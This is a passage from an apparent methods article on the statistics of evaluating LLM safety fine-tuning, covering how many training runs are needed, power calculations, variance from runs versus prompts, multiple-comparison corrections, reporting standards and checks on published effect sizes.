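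If GuardReasoner's runs vary as much as RealGuard's, the variance of the difference rises from σ²/3 to σ²/3 + σ², so the standard error doubles. All three Holm-adjusted p-values rise from 0.012 to about 0.048, which is only just significant. A permutation test gives a similar answer without assuming normality. If the methods were equivalent, GuardReasoner would have the lowest of the four scores at a given size with probability 1/4, and at all three sizes with probability 1/64, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.031. This is still fairly good evidence of an improvement, but weaker than a p-value of 0.012 would be.

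The mean F1 score also varies less between runs than the scores it averages, so three runs can be enough for an overall score but far too few for a single category. On harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, the largest RealGuard model scored 92.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points between runs. The 95% interval extends about ten points each way, so the model's 0.9-point lead over GuardReasoner is weak evidence that it performs better there.

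### When three runs are enough

The most obvious argument for stopping at three runs is that training takes computing time and money. One RealGuard run took about 24, 60 or 120 GPU-hours, depending on the size of the model. Three runs at each size took about 600 GPU-hours in total, and 29 would have taken almost 6,000. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $37.95 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini once on one dataset and $17.42 on the other, and they repeated the training only on the cheaper dataset.

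Running more seeds leaves less compute for testing other base models. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models. Repeated runs are the right choice for a claim about that one model, but five base models with one run each usually provide more information about models in general, because the variation between their results already includes the variation between runs. However, one run per model isn't enough to tell whether a poor result comes from the base model or from bad luck in training.

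When the effect is very large, three runs leave little doubt. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) used two methods to train a small model to repair computer programs, with three runs of each. The new method's average success rate was 4.2 to 5.0 points higher, depending on the test condition, and its worst run beat the old method's best by more than three points. For each method, the original run was within 0.15 points of the average of its two repeats. A Mann–Whitney test would still give p = 0.10, so the six scores are more convincing than the test. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also uses three runs, and plots each one, for every version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on good or bad advice. Plotting the runs separately takes little space and would make a single bad run visible.

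Testing many settings can also make up for having few runs in each. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammatical constructions, compared three seeds in 3,264 combinations of construction type and configuration. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest and lowest seeds differed by a median of 0.02, but by 0.16 or more in a tenth of the combinations. Readers can therefore trust the overall pattern more than the result for any single combination.

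Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used three seeds to study 32 cognitive biases, such as changing a decision because the options are worded differently. They fine-tuned two base models, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, and changing the seed made only a small difference. The pattern across 32 biases is much more reliable than the score for any one of them. Measuring more biases doesn't add base models, however, so Itzhak and colleagues also checked the pattern on existing versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

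A study with many settings can estimate the variation between runs well, even with three runs in each. If the standard deviation is similar in *K* settings with *n* runs each, the analyst can average the variances:

$$s_p^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k^2$$

The pooled estimate has *K*(*n* − 1) degrees of freedom. In the example study, each fine-tuning method has 22 settings, which would give 44 degrees of freedom before exclusions. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation would then be 0.83 to 1.26 times the estimate, compared with 0.52 to 6.3 times for a single setting. The 95% interval for one setting's mean would shrink from ± 2.48 to ± 1.16 standard deviations. Taraghi and colleagues averaged the runs before reporting their standard deviations, so calculating the pooled estimate would require the individual scores rather than the published tables.

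Pooling, like averaging, assumes that the settings behave alike. With 66 runs per method, a study that saw no failures could conclude that the failure rate was below about 4%. But failures often cluster in particular settings. At least 83% of the Prompt-Tuning runs on Llama failed, compared with at most 17% on the other three base models, so a pooled failure rate would be far too low for Llama.

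## Planning a new evaluation or checking a finished one

Suppose a developer wants to know which of four fine-tuning methods keeps one base model safest. The smallest difference worth detecting is five points. Scores from repeated training runs of one method have a standard deviation of about three points. Because the developer is comparing methods, the unit of analysis is the training run.

### How many runs the plan needs

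For one pair of methods at 80% power, the usual formula gives

$$n\approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times 3}{5}\right)^2=5.6$$

or six runs per method. Four methods make six pairs. A Bonferroni correction for six tests raises 1.96 to 2.64, and the formula then gives 8.7, or nine runs per method.

Both numbers are slightly too low because the formula treats the standard deviation as known, while a t-test estimates it from the runs. With nine runs per method, the corrected critical value is 3.01 instead of 2.64, and the power is only 69%. The developer can recover some of the lost power by estimating one standard deviation from all four methods together.

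| Comparisons | Runs per method, normal approximation | Runs per method, t-test | Total runs, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| All six pairs of four methods | 9 | 10 | 40 |
| Three methods against one control | 8 | 9 | 36 |

The t-test numbers for four methods are based on the assumption that results vary equally between runs for all four. If that is doubtful, each test should use only the runs of the two methods it compares, and the six-pair plan then needs 11 runs per method. A Mann–Whitney test needs about 12.

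The last row suits a developer who already uses one method and only wants to know whether another is better. Comparing the current method, the control, with each of the other three takes three tests instead of six. The control is in all three, so an extra control run adds more power than an extra run of any other method. The best ratio of control runs to runs of each other method is √3 to 1. By the normal approximation, 11 control runs and six of each other method are enough. That is 29 runs in total, compared with 32 for equal groups and 36 for testing all six pairs. However, this plan has less power to rank the other three methods against each other.

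The required number of runs depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation and the difference the developer wants to detect. If the standard deviation is four points, the normal approximation for six pairs gives 16 runs per method instead of nine. With the original standard deviation, it gives 25 if the developer wants to detect a difference of three points instead of five.

A developer who wants to compare four methods but can do only 20 training runs should probably drop two of the methods. Comparing two methods with ten runs each gives 94% power to detect a five-point difference, while comparing all four with five runs each gives about 39% power for any one pair after correction for multiple comparisons.

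A rank-based test also needs enough data to reach the corrected threshold at all.

| Comparisons | Bonferroni threshold | Fewest pairs, signed-rank | Fewest runs per method, Mann–Whitney |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.0083 | 8 | 5 |
| 11 | 0.0045 | 9 | 6 |
| 36 | 0.0014 | 11 | 7 |

Holm's procedure requires the same minimum numbers of runs, but a good plan needs far more. With five runs per method and six comparisons, the Mann–Whitney test is significant only if every run of one method beats every run of the other. If the true difference is five points, this happens 25% of the time.

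### Whether to buy runs, prompts or responses

Suppose an evaluator trains a method *R* times and sends each model the same *P* prompts, *K* times each. The variance of the method's mean score is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{x})=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{RPK}$$

The first term comes from random variation in training, the second from the choice of prompts, and the third from random variation in the responses. A run may also be weak on particular prompts, which adds a term divided by *RP*. An evaluator who samples only one response per prompt can't separate this term from the third.

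If a method's models respond safely 90% of the time, a single label has a standard deviation of 30 points. Suppose the standard deviation is 24 points between prompts and 18 between responses to the same prompt (variances add, and 24² + 18² = 30²). With 330 prompts, random variation in the responses then contributes 18²/330, or about 1.0, to the measured variance of 9 between runs, and training contributes the other 8.0.

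| Design | Standard error of one method's score | Standard error of the difference between two methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 runs, 330 prompts, 1 response | 1.63 | 1.34 |
| 20 runs | 1.48 | 0.95 |
| 660 prompts | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| 2 responses per prompt | 1.61 | 1.30 |

The developer should add more prompts to estimate how safe one method is, but more training runs to compare two methods. Both methods in a comparison get the same prompts, so the variance from the choice of prompts cancels.

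Pairing by prompt cancels the prompt term completely only if the gap between the methods is the same on every prompt, or if the claim covers only these 330 prompts. If the gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error for a claim about new prompts is 1.50 points instead of 1.34. Pairing doesn't remove the run term or the response term. Training both methods with the same random seed might make their random variation slightly more similar, but it isn't safe to assume this when planning.

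Responses are cheap, so the developer should still collect a sensible number from each run. If one training run costs as much as *T* responses, the most efficient number of responses per run for a comparison is

$$PK=\frac{\sigma_{\text{response}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}\sqrt{T}$$

If a training run costs as much as 10,000 responses, this gives about 640 responses per run, or about two for each of the 330 prompts. Beyond that, the money is better spent on another run.

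### What to fix before training starts

An evaluator who makes the following choices after seeing the scores can unintentionally pick the options that give the more interesting result.

| Decision | Choice in the worked plan |
|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One training run |
| Primary outcome | Percentage of safe responses over all 330 prompts |
| Family of tests | The six pairs of methods on the primary outcome; category results are exploratory |
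| Exclusions | Models rated below 4 out of 10 for conversation, under every method |
| Margin | A loss of up to two points is acceptable |

The choice of non-inferiority margin affects how many training runs are needed. Ten runs per method are enough to detect a five-point difference, but if two methods are equally safe, a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin will succeed only 43% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes about 28 runs per method. The developer has to do the additional runs or give up the claim that the new method is no worse.

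Both groups in a comparison should have the same exclusion rule. Taraghi and colleagues removed models whose conversational ability had collapsed from their main experiments, but did not filter the models trained on programming because their quality test didn't suit code. They then compared the two groups in matched pairs. A broken model could therefore stay in the programming group while a similar one was removed from the other, which makes their finding of no significant safety difference harder to interpret.

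The number of runs also belongs in the plan. If a developer adds training runs in five equal batches, tests after each one and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a protocol for evaluating language models on software engineering, proposes sampling until the confidence interval is narrower than a chosen width or the budget runs out. This rule is safer because it doesn't favour either model, but sampling is more likely to stop when the results happen to look stable, so the final interval can be somewhat too narrow. Ortin recommends reporting the stopping rule and assessing it together with the interval's coverage.

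### What to report

A plot with one point per training run is the most useful figure in a study like this, and 40 points fit easily into one small chart. The text can then give each comparison in a sentence, such as this made-up one:

> IA³ scored 5.2 points higher than P-Tuning (95% interval corrected for six comparisons, 1.5 to 8.9; raw p = 0.0004, corrected p = 0.003). Each method had ten runs, and none failed or were excluded.

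The difference in points is already an effect size, and here it is more informative than a standardised one because readers can convert it into a number of unsafe responses. To apply a different correction for multiple comparisons, readers need the exact uncorrected p-value and the total number of tests, including those with non-significant results.

The evalci library by Chandrahas automatically prints a similar line with the difference, its interval, the test, the p-value and *n*. Whoever reports the result still has to explain what *n* counts and state how many other comparisons there were.

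The reporting standard in SafeLLM4SE also includes the exact prompts, the temperature, the model version, and the date and time of the evaluation. The date matters for commercial models because a provider can change a model without changing its name. For studies with an automatic judge, Arawjo adds the judge's version and prompt, the method for selecting responses for human labelling, and the agreement between the judge and humans in each condition.

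### Where guidance and software disagree

According to Arawjo, NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute have proposed guidelines under which evaluators should quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals and mitigate the errors of automatic judges. Arawjo objects that such proposals often don't specify a method, and that the concrete recommendations tend to assume large benchmarks. The NIST report by Keller and colleagues, for example, analyses only binary data. Evaluators therefore depend on their software's defaults, which differ between packages.

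| | SafeLLM4SE | evalstats | evalci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum sample | Chosen by the user; 30 in its example | 15 items | None given |
| Interval for a paired difference | Bootstrap | Bonett–Price for pass/fail data, logit-t for continuous scores | Bootstrap |
| Many comparisons | No procedure | Intervals and p-values corrected for all pairs | Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg |
| Repeated runs | Repeated responses only | Accepts them, but validation of the intervals is still to come | Treats repeated responses as clusters |

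The clearest disagreement is about the bootstrap. Two of the three use it for differences, but Arawjo strongly advises against it with fewer than 100 items. In one demonstration, Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting users' messages into categories, using 20 test items drawn repeatedly from a set of 120. Even after a correction for all 28 pairs, at least one bootstrap interval missed the true difference about 90% of the time. With the evalstats intervals, this happened 0.6% of the time.

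The better intervals could not make up for the small sample. They ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws with 20 items, compared with 97% with 80 items. Someone who picked the prompt with the highest score on 20 items would have chosen a suboptimal one 43% of the time.

With three training runs, a 95% bootstrap interval for the mean runs from the lowest score to the highest. One resample in 27 consists entirely of the lowest score and one in 27 entirely of the highest, and both shares are larger than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end. If scores are symmetrically distributed, this range contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

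Arawjo describes the 15-item minimum in evalstats as loosely based on simulations, in which false positives were hardest to control at that size without losing power. The minimum applies to test items and human labels, not to the number of training runs. Ten runs per method can be enough in the worked plan because the difference to be detected is large compared with the variation between runs. But none of the three packages offers a validated default for that plan, so the developer would have to run ordinary t-tests or Mann–Whitney tests and correct for multiple comparisons separately.

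Software can also hide the choice of unit. Ortin demonstrates SafeLLM4SE on the 164 programming problems of the HumanEval benchmark. On average, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 93.4% of them over 30 complete executions (95% interval 92.9% to 93.8%), and a small Qwen model solved 82.4% over 67 executions. Gemini scored higher in all 2,010 possible pairs of executions.

These intervals apply only to the 164 problems, as Ortin states. The variance formula can roughly estimate how precise the score is for programming problems in general, with no run term because each model has only one set of weights. Gemini's executions had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If responses to different problems are independent, that implies a standard deviation of about 14 points between responses to the same problem and about 21 points between problems. Dividing 21 by √164 gives a standard error of 1.6 points,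 so the 95% interval is about 3.2 points each way, roughly eight times as wide as the published one. Adding problems would narrow this interval, since more executions would have little effect.

### Questions to ask about a finished paper

*Acceptance Cards* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) is a protocol for judging claims that a defence makes fine-tuning safer. It warns that an apparent improvement can come from sampling noise, artifacts of the subjects tested, a loss of capability or a mechanism that does not transfer. Statistical tests mainly address sampling noise. A reader can check how a paper handles it by asking a few questions, most of which can be answered from the published tables.

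1. What does *n* count? A sample size in the thousands is suspicious if the study has only a few dozen tasks, or if the claim is about a training method and there are only three runs.
2. Could the test have been significant? P-values of exactly 0.25, 0.125 or 0.0625 from a signed-rank test, or 0.10 from a Mann–Whitney test of three runs against three, are often the lowest possible ones.
3. How many tests did the authors run? A table that lists only significant results, without a total, leaves the reader unable to judge how many are false positives.
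4. What supports a claim of "no difference"? A p-value above 0.05, with no interval or margin, is not enough.
5. Do the runs add up? The number of models analysed should equal the number trained minus the number excluded, for each method separately. A method that lost many more runs than the others may look safer than it is.
6. Are the intervals possible? An interval that extends above 100% or has no width comes from the wrong formula.
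7. Are the effect sizes possible? A correlation-type effect size, usually written *r*, can't be above 1.

The example study fails the last check. For the difference in safety between Qwen and Gemma, Taraghi and colleagues report an effect size of 1.0066. They don't give a formula, but their numbers reveal it. A common effect size for the signed-rank test is

$$r=\frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *z* normally comes from the rank sum, by subtracting its expected value and dividing by its standard deviation. If all 12 of 12 pairs favour the same model, *z* is 3.06 and *r* is 0.88. Some software instead calculates the exact p-value, here 2/4,096, and then finds the *z* that would give the same p-value under a normal distribution. That *z* is 3.49, and dividing it by √12 gives 1.0066.

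Two p-values in Taraghi and colleagues' paper support this explanation. LoRA's safety gain over the base models has p = 0.0587, which corresponds to *z* = 1.89. Dividing *z* by the square root of 22, the number of LoRA settings, gives 0.403, which matches the published effect size of 0.4031. In a comparison of bias between Llama and Qwen, the published effect size is 0.7510 and p is 0.056. With 12 pairs, that effect size corresponds to an exact p-value of 0.0093, which becomes 0.056 when multiplied by six for the Bonferroni correction. The 12 pairs are probably the 16 settings that Gemma shares with the other base models, minus the four with Prompt-Tuning, where too many Llama runs failed.

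The mistake doesn't weaken the finding, because an effect size of 1.0066 means that Qwen's change in safety was better than Gemma's in all 12 matched settings. But it makes the verbal labels misleading. Taraghi and colleagues interpret their effect sizes with a scale designed for Cohen's *d* (a difference divided by a standard deviation), on which 1.2 is "very large" and 2.0 is "huge". An *r* calculated from exact p-values never exceeds 1.18, however many pairs agree, so no result could reach either threshold.

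The *matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation*, which Ortin recommends, avoids the problem. It subtracts the sum of the negative ranks from the sum of the positive ranks and divides by the sum of all ranks, so 12 of 12 pairs in the same direction give exactly 1. For the eight changes in the earlier signed-rank example, the correlation is (3 − 33)/36 = −0.83.

A reader can also use the formula to recover p-values that the tables leave out. For example, Gemma was more accurate than Llama on nationality questions without enough context, with the same effect size of 0.7510. The table gives no p-value for this result, but if the comparison also has 12 pairs, the corrected value is again 0.056, just above the threshold.
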